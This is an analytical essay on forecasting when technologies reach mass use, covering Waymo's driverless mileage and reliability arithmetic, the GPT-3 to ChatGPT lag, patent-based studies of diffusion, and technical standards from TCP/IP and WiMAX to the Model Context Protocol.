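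Mass use would also require enough customers. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though cars moving into position to serve new areas could also explain the increase.

Lee forecast better than the executives despite knowing much less about the technology, probably in part because Lee had no product to sell. But I wouldn't give the thirty-year rule too much credit, because Lee's window for the first sales was ten years wide and the harder half of the forecast is still unresolved.

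How far away is wide adoption? Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or 200 million a year. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion. Waymo therefore accounts for about one mile in 15,000, and if "common" means 20% of all miles, driverless cars have to grow about 3,000-fold from Waymo's current level. The date depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

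| If driverless miles grow | Where the rate comes from | 20% of US miles |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 22 months | Waymo's weekly rides, May 2024 to March 2026 | 2033 |
| Twofold every year | A round number for comparison | 2038 |
| 50% a year | Waymo's California rides, September 2025 to September 2026 | 2046 |

All three dates assume that growth stays exponential, but growth on an S-curve slows well before the ceiling. They also leave out Waymo's competitors, and including them would bring the dates forward a little. And 20% of all miles is a demanding threshold. If "common" only means that most people in large American cities can hail a driverless car, that could happen much sooner. Waymo's list includes 15 more US cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

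Lee's forecast for the 2030s is still plausible, but it requires continued funding and growth of roughly 85% a year until the end of 2039. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why one good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability

Much of the wait between the desert race and the first public rides comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is the reliability per step multiplied by itself 100 times:

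| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Each row has one-tenth the error rate of the row above it. A demonstration can hide this difference. A system that completes the task 37% of the time has a 75% chance of at least one success in three tries, and a video of that success looks the same as one of a system that works 99% of the time.

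We can also work out how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability r in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below r, we need enough trials that a system failing at rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

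It takes about 300 failure-free trials to show that failures are rarer than one in 100, and about 3,000 to show that they are rarer than one in 1,000.

The winning car in the desert race drove 132 miles without a failure. If we treat each mile as a trial, we can conclude only that its failure rate was below about one every 44 miles. Human drivers in the United States have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles and a fatal one far less often. The car could have been thousands of times worse than a human driver and still had a good chance of winning.

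Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show that it is at least as safe, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the car's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

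Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be tested over fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, drove only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes. Around the time Musk and Zimmer were making their forecasts, Google's cars hadn't driven far enough to show a lower injury rate, let alone a lower death rate.

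Waymo has since reported 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The total had passed 300 million by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). The crash comparison is Waymo's own and covers five metropolitan areas, but the distance is now long enough to compare injury rates. It may still be too short to compare death rates, because 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

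Waymo started selling rides before its cars had driven 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock had argued that nobody could drive that far before release, and that developers would need other ways to show that their cars were safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the tradeoff in releasing early. Cars on public roads might improve faster and so save more lives overall, but public anger after a crash could stop the industry altogether. We can therefore use the arithmetic to estimate how long outsiders will have to wait for good evidence, but not to predict a launch date. That wait also explains why a regulator or an insurer might reasonably be slow to accept a prototype.

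The arithmetic also assumes that every mistake ruins the task, but engineers can make many mistakes recoverable. Waymo's cars can stop and get help from a remote team, which happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. If requests for help came at random, nearly half of all 132-mile drives would include at least one. A commercial service can therefore work without a perfect driver, as long as the car notices most of its problems in time and somebody is there to help. These figures don't show that the cars have barely improved since 2005, because city streets are far harder than a closed desert course.

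### GPT-3 to ChatGPT in thirty months

Language models reached mass use much faster. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and opened a paid service for selected developers the following month. It released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. By the third quarter of 2024, a little over four years after the paper, more than 20% of American workers were using generative AI.

GPT-3 may not be the right prototype. It could write fluently on almost any subject, but it often ignored what users asked for. OpenAI spent part of the thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT training later models on examples written by people and on people's rankings of different answers. If we count from 2003, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published an early neural language model, the lag to ChatGPT is 19 years, which is much closer to the lags for older computing technologies.

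Readiness levels wouldn't have given a clear answer here. In 2020, GPT-3 was close to ready for drafting advertising copy with a person checking every line, but far from ready as a general assistant that people could rely on. ChatGPT reached a mass audience without fully becoming such an assistant. People found it useful despite its mistakes.

### What a forecaster could have seen beforehand

Several differences between the two cases were visible in 2020, before anybody knew how either would turn out. The clearest is how much harm a mistake does. A bad paragraph from a language model wastes a few seconds, and the user can ask for another. If the model succeeds only 37% of the time and the user can easily recognise a good answer, it takes fewer than three tries on average to get one. A passenger in a driverless car can't reject a crash and try again. A level of reliability that is good enough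 for one product can therefore be useless for another.

The cost of reaching new users also differs greatly between products. OpenAI needed more computing power as ChatGPT grew, but its users already owned a phone or a computer. Waymo needs another car for roughly every 125 weekly rides, as well as depots, chargers, cleaners and remote staff. It has to prepare each city separately, and in California it needs the regulator's approval to expand. OpenAI could offer ChatGPT in many countries on the same day without applying for a licence in each one.

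In 2020, a forecaster could have predicted that language models would spread faster than self-driving cars by comparing how serious their mistakes are, what equipment each user needs and what permissions are required. Predicting the thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT would have been much harder. Developers had been able to buy access to GPT-3 for more than two years without anything like ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview". Two cases are also too few to show how much each factor matters. To find that out, somebody would have to rate many new prototypes on all three factors in advance.

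The ratings would also have to be for particular uses. Long before any company sold driverless rides, some cars came with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a steady distance from the car ahead, as American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It* described. Because a human driver was there to catch its mistakes, it could go on sale at a level of reliability that would have been unacceptable in a driverless car. A language model that drafts an email for someone to check has ChatGPT's advantages, but if the same model has to make 100 bank transfers in a row with nobody checking, 99% reliability per transfer leaves a 63% chance that at least one goes wrong.

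## Do patents and papers predict which technologies spread, and when?

Researchers can use patents to estimate roughly how fast a technology is improving and, to some extent, how other inventors will reuse it. There is much less evidence that patents or papers can predict when the public will use it. Studies that track public adoption mostly start with technologies that succeeded, so they are a poor guide to whether a new one will.

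### From patents to job adverts

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, searched for new technologies in the wording of patents. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published their study in 2025. They took about three million patents that American inventors had applied for between 1976 and 2014, collected the two-word phrases in them, and applied a series of filters:

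| Filter | What remained |
|---|---|
| The phrase appears at least twice in the same patent | 17 million phrases |
| It was not in everyday English before 1970 | 1.5 million phrases |
| The patents containing it have at least 1,000 citations in total, adjusted for field and year | 36,563 phrases |
| It matches a Wikipedia page that looks like a page about a technology | 4,277 phrases |
| Patents mentioning it took off after 1976 | 1,899 phrases, describing 1,286 technologies |

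The Wikipedia filter checks for section headings like "applications" or "types", which leads it to keep phrases such as "fingerprint sensor" and drop ones such as "performance metrics". Three research assistants sorted a random sample by hand, and the filter agreed with 73% of the answers they were confident about.

Each technology also gets an "emergence year", when its patents took off. This is the first year in which a phrase appears in at least 100 patents, weighted by citations, and that number then grows by at least 10% a year for five years.

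To see which of the 1,286 technologies mattered to business, Kalyani and colleagues searched 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors. They classed the 276 technologies mentioned in more than 100 calls as having a large economic impact. They did not use the calls to choose the original 1,286.

The last step was to search roughly 200 million online job adverts from 2010 to 2019. About 51 million mentioned at least one of the technologies, and the 276 high-impact ones accounted for 77% of those. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 adverts, 91% of the mentions referred to a task the worker would have to do, such as entering data on a touch screen.

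### Where the 50 years come from

For each technology, Kalyani and colleagues divided an urban area's share of the job adverts mentioning it by the area's share of all job adverts. An area with 2% of the American adverts mentioning smartphones and 1% of all American adverts gets a ratio of 2. They calculated this ratio for 917 urban areas and divided its standard deviation by its mean. The result, the coefficient of variation, is zero when a technology's adverts are spread across areas in proportion to all adverts.

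For the high-impact technologies, the coefficient averaged 5.58 in the emergence year and fell by 0.068 a year. At that pace, it would take 5.58 / 0.068 = 82 years to reach zero. When Kalyani and colleagues used all the technologies and compared each one only with itself at different ages, the coefficient fell by 0.153 a year, which gives 54 years to reach zero. The abstract's "around 50 years" matches the second estimate.

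Both figures come from extending a straight line well beyond the data, which cover ten years of job adverts and few technologies more than 30 years old. The concentration of high-impact jobs fell by only about a third in the first 30 years. Kalyani and colleagues found little sign that the decline departed from a straight line in that period, but if it slows later, full dispersal could take far longer or never happen.

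A coefficient of zero is also a very demanding target, since college graduates have a coefficient of 2.90 across the same areas. A technology's jobs would be as evenly spread as graduates after about 35 or 39 years, depending on which of the two straight lines is used.

A forecaster interested in use should also separate the people who use a technology from those who build it. The coefficient fell by about 3.6% a year for jobs using a technology, but only 1.4% a year for jobs researching, developing or producing it. At those rates, it halves in 19 years for users and 50 years for builders. The software that sorted the adverts classified only 63% to 68% of a test sample correctly. Errors like these usually make two groups look more alike, so the real gap may be larger.

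Even the jobs that involve using a technology only partly measure its use by the public. Millions of people can own a smartphone without any employer mentioning it in a job advert. Employers may also stop mentioning a technology once they expect everybody to know it, as Kalyani and colleagues acknowledge.

### Choosing winners in hindsight

The filters rely on information that nobody had when the technologies were new. The citation counts run to 2018, and a technology that inventors tried and dropped is unlikely to have the required citations, Wikipedia page and five years of growth. The results therefore describe how successful technologies spread, which is what Kalyani and colleagues set out to study, but not how likely a new technology is to succeed.

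The 1,899 phrases in the final sample are about one in 800 of the 1.5 million new phrases. This isn't a success rate for new technologies, because most of the phrases that dropped out probably never named a technology.

Business attention didn't help predict which technologies would spread quickly either. Kalyani and colleagues found no economically significant difference in the speed of geographic spread between technologies mentioned often in earnings calls and those mentioned rarely.

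Household ownership figures in Woo and Magee (2017), *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, allow a rough check on whether the emergence year comes at a steady interval before wide use:

| Technology | On the market | Patents take off | Five years of growth complete | In 10% of US households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1975 | 1982 | 1987 | 1985 |
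| Mobile phone | 1983 | 1985 | 1990 | 1993 |
| Self-driving car | 2020 (Waymo's public rides) | 2007 | 2012 | Not yet |

The patent signal would have come two years after 10% of households had a personal computer, but three years before 10% had a mobile phone. For self-driving cars, it came eight years before the first sales to the general public, and the cars have not yet reached 10% of households. Three cases are too few to settle the question, but the interval between signal and adoption clearly varies. The first sales of personal computers would have given an earlier warning than the patents.

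### Do faster-improving technologies spread faster?

Patents might still help indirectly. If better and cheaper products win more customers, a technology that improves quickly should spread quickly, so a forecaster could look for signs of rapid improvement in patents.

Woo and Magee tested the first half of this idea on 18 products in the United States, from cars and washing machines to DVD players and hospital scanners. They matched each product to a core technology and measured how fast that technology improved. For electric motors they used power per kilogram, and for microprocessors the number of transistors on a chip. They then fitted this equation:

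ln(speed) = m + γk

Here k is the yearly improvement in per cent, and speed is the percentage points of potential users a product gains each year. For the period from market entry to 10% of users, γ was 0.031, so a technology that improved 10 percentage points faster each year spread about 36% faster.

The improvement rate explained less of the variation in adoption speed as technologies came closer to mass use. It explained 45% of the variation up to 10% of users, 26% between 10% and 30%, and 15% between 30% and 50%, where the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

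The equation also misses a lot in individual cases. Several products share a core technology, so it gives them the same forecast:

| Core technology | Improvement per year | Years to 10% of households, from the equation | Actual years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 36% | 8 | Tablet 8, personal computer 11, laptop 19 |
| Electric motors | 3% | 22 | Refrigerator 13, clothes dryer 19, washing machine 26, air conditioning 28, dishwasher 50 |

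Woo and Magee fitted the equation to all 18 products, leaving none to test it on. Every product eventually reached more than 50% of its potential users, so the sample has no failures. Some of the improvement rates come from data collected long after the product went on sale.

A bigger problem is that the products based on faster-improving technologies are also the newer ones. The seven products launched before 1940 all depend on technologies that improved by about 7% a year or less, while the 11 launched since 1965 all depend on technologies that improved by more than 15% a year. The later products may have spread faster for other reasons, such as higher incomes or homes that already had electricity. When refitted to the 11 newer products alone, the early-stage equation explains only about 1% of the variation in how fast they spread. Eleven products are too few to rule out a real effect,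 but the equation is unlikely to help much in choosing between two modern technologies.

### Estimating improvement from patents

The second half of the idea is to estimate the improvement rate from patents, because few technologies have long performance records. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates rates for 1,757 groups of patents, which cover 97% of the US patent system from 1976 to 2015.

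Singh and colleagues measured how central each patent is in the citation network. Patents cite earlier patents, forming chains of citations, and a patent is central if it lies on many of these chains. Patents in fast-improving fields tend to be more central, perhaps because those fields borrow more ideas from elsewhere. To compare patents from different years and fields, the researchers checked each patent's centrality against randomly rewired versions of the network, which gave it a score between 0 and 1.

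They then fitted an equation to 30 technologies with measured improvement rates. Leaving out a statistical correction factor, it is

k = exp(6.22X − 4.97)

where X is the average centrality of a group's patents and k is the yearly improvement as a fraction. An average centrality of 0.3 gives about 4% a year, 0.5 gives 15% and 0.7 gives 54%. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a type of network management software.

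In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, the correlation between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate was 0.8, so centrality explained about 64% of the variation. That is impressive for a measure based only on citations. However, the technologies with measured rates cover less than 15% of American patents. The groups with the fastest predicted rates are mostly software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods, so those predictions are the hardest to check.

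If patent centrality explains 64% of the variation in improvement, improvement explains 45% of the variation in early spread, and the errors are unrelated, then patent centrality explains about 29% of the variation in early spread. For the stage between 30% and 50% of users, the figure is about 9%. Both estimates are on the high side because they don't account for the problem with launch dates.

### Predicting what inventors will do

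A more direct approach is to predict how a patented idea will develop using information from its first year. Yousef, Ye and Cheng tried this in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (October 2026), using 201,710 new technologies in American patents from 2002 to 2022. They defined a new technology as a pair of classification codes appearing together on a patent for the first time, and counted later patents with the same pair as reuse.

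They sorted the technologies by how their reuse changed over 20 years. In the largest group, 69% of the total, reuse kept growing and took an average of 13.4 years to reach half its final count. Reuse levelled off earlier in a second group, and stopped growing almost at once in a third, which made up 3% of the total. They then used a model to predict each technology's group from seven first-year features, such as the number of early patents and how many fields those patents covered.

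Yousef and colleagues trained their seven-feature model on 60% of the technologies and tested it on the other 40%. It scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model given only the year each technology appeared scored 0.874. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.8% with the seven features and 86.9% with the year alone.

The year a technology appeared is so informative partly because the records end in 2022. A technology that appeared in 2019 has only about three years of data, and its curve is flat after that whatever inventors did next. Most of the technologies that seemed to stop growing early were recent. Yousef and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only technologies with ten full years of data. The score fell to 0.661, compared with 0.621 for the year alone. Most of that fall came from using a shorter period, which makes the groups harder to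 tell apart, but the features still improved only a little on the year alone.

The test was also easier than real forecasting. Yousef and colleagues split the technologies at random, so the model could train on some technologies from 2010 before predicting others from the same year. A real forecaster has to train on older technologies and predict newer ones. The sample leaves out every technology with fewer than 20 reuses, so the model can't estimate whether a new idea will catch on.

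An earlier attempt, *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation Network* (2012), used changes in a patent's citations to detect new fields. Its model omitted patent law, examiners' habits and unexpected discoveries, all of which affect the patent record.

### Reuse by inventors and use by the public

Even a perfect forecast of reuse would be a forecast about inventors. The averages that Kalyani and colleagues give for their 1,286 technologies show how far this can be from wider use:

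| Mentions in earnings calls | Average patents per technology | Average job adverts per technology |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7,682 | 141,634 |
| 10 to 99 | 4,287 | 26,128 |
| Fewer than 10 | 3,005 | 1,165 |

The top group has about 2.6 times as many patents as the bottom group, but more than 120 times as many job adverts. Thousands of inventors can therefore work on a technology that hardly appears in the labour market. One example from the bottom group is the NMOS transistor. Electronic components like this can still be very important inside other products, even though employers don't advertise for people to operate them.

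In *New Things Under the Sun*, a series reviewing innovation research, Clancy concludes that inventors patent fewer than half of their inventions and that patents "(weakly) predict innovation".

### From science to patent

Papers could give earlier warning than patents if science reliably came first by a known number of years. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reviews two kinds of evidence on this. One compares changes in research funding with later changes in the productivity of related industries. The other looks at the academic papers that patents cite. Both suggest that a basic discovery takes about 20 years to affect technology in a leading economy such as the United States.

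Clancy then adds 54 years for the technology to reach the average person in the world, for a total of 74 years. The 54 years is the midpoint between the time average world income takes to catch up with income in the leading countries (about 60 years) and the time life expectancy takes (about 48 years). This method suits Clancy's goal of estimating the worldwide benefits of science, but it doesn't track technologies themselves, so it is poorly suited to dating the spread of a single one, such as a phone app.

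The 20-year figure is more relevant, but it is also an average across very different fields. In 2018 only about 26% of patents cited a scientific article directly, and papers that no patent ever cites have no lag to measure. A patent may also cite a 20-year-old paper for background even though inventors applied its main idea much sooner.

Delays in AI have been both long and short. ChatGPT came 19 years after Bengio's neural language model, which is very close to Clancy's average, but GPT-3 went on sale only a month after its paper. As with self-driving cars, the lag depends on which starting point the forecaster picks.

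Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, looked for such delays within AI, using 20,000 preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) and 10,000 American patents. In all eight topics, patenting seemed to come before the papers, by 2.5 to 8 years. Bin Ramli presents this only as a pattern in this sample, and the sample could easily produce it. The preprints run into 2026, when their number jumps because of how the database was indexed, while the patents stop in 2025 and many recent applications aren't public yet. The patents were therefore likely to peak first. An eight-year shift also leaves only about 11 quarters of overlap between the two series.

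Bin Ramli also tested whether growth in the number of papers on a topic predicted growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models. The test found no statistically significant link for any of the eight topics. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.81, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the highest was for large language models. With only about ten years of quarterly data, the test could have missed a modest effect. Bin Ramli did not run a test on later data, and computing power measures what AI companies spend, not how many people use their products.

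### Would these signals work for frontier AI?

Patent applications become public too late to give much warning of a fast software launch. According to Bin Ramli, they typically take 18 to 36 months to enter public databases. If OpenAI had applied for a patent on the day it published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, the application would have become public between November 2021 and May 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it might have launched before the application was public. Singh and colleagues' method would have taken even longer, because it measures a patent's centrality three years after the patent is granted.

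Some important work may never appear in a patent. American law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, which makes some software hard to patent, and a company can keep a training method secret instead. Papers also leave out some work. Clancy points out that large labs outside academia now drive progress in AI, and they can choose what to publish and when.

Papers were a better predictor than patents in the case of GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper came out 30 months before ChatGPT, but it was hard to know then that it mattered more than the thousands of other papers on AI. Counting papers wouldn't have helped identify it.

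The older patent record is also hard to use. Kalyani and colleagues date the takeoff of machine learning patents to 1992 in one part of their study and 1994 in another. Personal computers reached half of American households 17 years after their patents took off, and the same gap would have put mass use of machine learning at around 2010. That date is reasonable if mass use includes the spam filters and search engines that people used without thinking of them as AI, but it is more than ten years too early for chatbots and other AI that people knowingly use.

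Patent counts are also a poor guide to where people will use AI. About half of US patent applications come from residents of other countries, so the totals don't measure American invention alone. Within the United States, 56% of the places that pioneered the high-impact technologies were in Silicon Valley or Northeastern cities. Jobs in those technologies took decades to spread to the rest of the country, whereas most generative AI traffic already came from outside the United States within a month of ChatGPT's launch.

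## Do technical standards signal that mass use is near?

A new technical standard is better evidence than a patent that an industry intends to use a technology, but it is a poor guide to when the public will use it. The internet's TCP/IP protocols took about 16 years to reach wide use after the standard was published, and Wi-Fi took about 9. OSI and WiMAX also had strong official or industry backing but never came into wide use. For AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using other software, the main interface standard came after the first working products but before most of the use. Official work on agents' identity and security is behind both the products and the interface standard.

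### What a standard does for adoption

An interface standard is a published set of rules for connecting products. A laptop from one company can use a router from another because both follow the Wi-Fi standard. *The Link Between Standardization and Economic Growth* (2022), a review of the research, associates interface standards with wider adoption and with network effects, which make a product more useful as more people own compatible products.

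A common interface also makes buying early less risky. If the router's maker goes out of business, the laptop will still work with another company's router. Suppliers gain too, because a chip company can make one part for the whole market instead of a different part for each customer, which lowers the price.

By contrast, safety and management standards often arrive once a technology is already common. Safety standards limit how dangerous a product may be, and management standards describe how a company should run its affairs. The American rule requiring seat belts in new cars took effect in 1968, decades after most families had a car. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its management standard for AI in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, which was too late to be an early sign of mass use.

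### Do more standards lead to more investment?

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Technological Standardization, Endogenous Productivity and Transitory Dynamics* (Baron and Schmidt, 2019), which places standards between patents and commercial use. Many patented inventions go unused, whereas a standard usually records an agreement among much of an industry to build the same thing.

Baron and Schmidt took their data from a database of more than 600 standard-setting organisations. American ones released 17,737 standards for information and communication technology (ICT) between 1975 and 2011, or about 120 a quarter. The researchers then asked whether industries that depend heavily on ICT invested more after the number of new standards rose. In simplified form, their equation for 61 industries is:

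investment rate = β₁(D × S₁) + β₂(D × S₂) + … + β₅(D × S₅) + other terms

The investment rate is this year's investment divided by last year's stock of capital. D is the share of an industry's inputs that comes from ICT industries, and S₁ to S₅ are the growth in new standards one to five years earlier. The other terms absorb lasting differences between industries and good or bad years for the whole economy. For equipment, the results were:

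| Years after the rise in standards | Coefficient (β) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00051 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.00078 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.00082 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00065 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.00040 | 0.027 |

The response probably starts within a year or so and is strongest in the third year. Baron and Schmidt put the delay at two years because that is when the effect first becomes clearly significant, but the first-year coefficient is already about 60% of the peak, and its p-value is only just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

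This delay applies to firms buying equipment, which can start long before most people use a technology. It may also be a poor guide to AI, which mostly reaches users as software. Investment in intellectual property, a category that mixes software with research and entertainment, showed no such rise. But Baron and Schmidt found more investment in software in a separate analysis of the whole economy, so the broad category may hide an effect on software.

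That second analysis used a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. The variables were output, investment, productivity and the number of new ICT standards, with three years of quarterly history for each. After a jump in new standards, output and investment rose along an S-curve. Productivity fell for a while before it rose, which Baron and Schmidt attribute to new technology being incompatible with the old. Share prices rose immediately, so investors seem to treat a standard as news about the future.

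Still, these jumps explained at most 8% of the ups and downs of the business cycle and 29% of slower movements. With about 120 new ICT standards a quarter, a forecaster needs to know which ones matter, and a rise in the total doesn't show that.

Mobile phone data allow a closer look at individual technologies. Baron and Schmidt looked at 7,658 devices and found that the number of models supporting 2G, 3G and 4G began to rise at about the time of each burst of standards documents. The timing matches well, but it shows when manufacturers started to offer these phones, not when most people had bought one. The comparison also covers only generations that succeeded.

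An interface standard can also come late. Railways in the American South adopted a common track gauge in 1886, long after trains came into use. Baron and Schmidt cite evidence that rail shipments then rose by 50%, largely because freight shifted from steamships.

Most later research is about who gains from a standard. In *Patents that Match your Standards*, Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago compared the wording of patents and standards, and found that firms whose patents were closest to a new standard went on to gain sales and market share. Baron and Spulber found that more firms closed after the standards they relied on were withdrawn. These results suggest that standards affect firms' business, but they don't show how many years pass between a standard and wide use.

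### TCP/IP and OSI

TCP/IP lets separate computer networks exchange data. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basic design in 1974. The specifications the internet adopted came out in September 1981, and the ARPANET switched to them in January 1983. About a fifth of Americans were online by 1997, 16 years after the specifications came out.

In the 1980s, many experts expected the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols to win out over TCP/IP. ISO published the OSI framework in 1984. A committee of the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department in 1985 to adopt OSI's transport protocol alongside TCP and eventually move to it. From August 1990, American federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. The government dropped that requirement in 1995, after TCP/IP had plainly won. Parts of OSI survive, including the format of the certificates that secure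 websites, but the full set never came into wide use.

In 1984, actual use was a better clue than official support to which standard would win. TCP/IP already ran on hundreds of machines, and the University of California, Berkeley had begun to distribute it with its version of the Unix operating system. OSI had more official support, but its committees were still writing many of the detailed protocols. Even so, nothing visible in 1984 pointed to 1997. Most of the public had no reason to go online until there was a web to look at, and Tim Berners-Lee didn't propose one until 1989.

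### Wi-Fi and WiMAX

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. It ran at two megabits a second, and a version more than five times as fast followed in 1999. By the end of 2006, nine years after the first version and seven after the faster one, about a third of American internet users had gone online wirelessly.

WiMAX was meant to provide wireless internet across whole cities, as Wi-Fi did within a house. The IEEE approved the mobile version in December 2005. A trade association was ready to certify products, Intel backed WiMAX heavily, and the American operator Sprint announced a national network in 2006. South Korea had a similar commercial service running that year, so WiMAX would also have passed the test that favoured TCP/IP over OSI, which was whether working products existed.

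Adding Wi-Fi's nine-year lag to 2005 would have given a forecast of wide WiMAX use in 2014. By then Sprint was moving its customers to LTE, the 4G standard that most of the world's mobile operators had chosen instead. Sprint closed its WiMAX network in 2016.

| Standard | Issued | Wide use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | 1981 | 1997 (a fifth of Americans online) | 16 years |
| OSI | 1984 | Never, as a full set | None |
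| Wi-Fi | 1997 | 2006 (a third of US internet users had tried wireless) | 9 years |
| Mobile WiMAX | 2005 | Never | None |

A household could adopt Wi-Fi on its own by buying a router and a laptop card, without a spectrum licence, whereas a WiMAX operator generally had to acquire spectrum and put up masts before it could serve its first customer. This difference was already visible when the standards were published. Driverless cars have a similar disadvantage to WiMAX when compared with chatbots.

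But operators do build expensive networks, as LTE's success shows. WiMAX lost mainly because operators could upgrade to LTE instead, and nobody could be sure in 2005 which one they would choose. LTE's first specifications weren't finished until 2008.

Two failures in four cases don't give a reliable failure rate, because these cases are famous for the rivalry between each winner and its competitor. They do show that a standard's issue date can look just as promising for a technology that fails as for one that succeeds.

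### The Model Context Protocol

ChatGPT could spread without a new interface standard because it ran in web browsers, which were already standardized. Agents need more than browser standards because a task such as preparing someone for a meeting may require them to read a calendar, search emails and open documents, all held by different companies.

Developers used to build a separate connector for each pairing of AI application and tool. If ten applications each have to work with 100 tools, that takes 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) described this problem and released MCP, a common protocol, as free and open software on 25 November 2024.

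Models could connect to other software before MCP. OpenAI, for example, had added plug-ins to ChatGPT in March 2023. When MCP was released, it was one company's proposal and therefore weak evidence that mass use was near. The evidence became much stronger when OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025 and Google did the same in April, because both were giving up some control over how their products connect to outside systems in order to use a competitor's design.

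In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. This made it safer for rivals to depend on the protocol. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that already supported it. It also counted 10,000 active servers, the programs that make a tool or data source available through MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported having 305 member organisations by October 2026.

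Use has since grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the MCP software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up nearly eightfold from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor count of users, though, because automated systems often download the same kit again every time a developer tests a program.

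Tool calls, the requests that an AI application sends through MCP, are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports 98 times as many calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 as in January, so calls nearly doubled each month on average. But the foundation doesn't give the January level, OpenAI was expanding the feature at the time, and one request from a user often produces several calls. Neither figure shows what share of people use agents, or how many firms have moved beyond trials.

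Growing use also led to a revision of the standard. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that MCP's designers first built it for one AI application talking to a program on the same computer. Some servers had to remember earlier requests, so a company with many servers had to keep sending each user back to the same one or share the information between them. The July 2026 version put everything needed into each request, so any free server could answer it. Because the growth came before this revision, a forecaster who treated every new version as an early signal of mass use would have partly reversed cause and effect.

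MCP therefore came after working prototypes but before most of the use, and then developed alongside that use. Baron and Schmidt's data would not have included MCP until December 2025 at the earliest, when developers were already downloading its kits more than 97 million times a month. The data leave out standards from a single company or ad hoc group unless a recognised body later adopts them, as ISO did with the DVD.

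### Official standards for agents

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026, 15 months after the release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The initiative supports industry standards and open protocols, funds research into how agents prove their identity, and produces voluntary guidelines.

By August 2026, firms and consumers were already deploying agents rapidly, according to *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a NIST article arguing that agents need a better identity system. Two months later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for such a system, but it is a blog post, not a standard. NIST's vocabulary for attacks on agents and defences against them is still a draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026.

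The organizations that set internet standards are working on narrower problems. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TCP/IP. One is writing a standard for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, though it includes no means of enforcement. The other is working on a way for bots to prove their identity cryptographically to the websites they visit.

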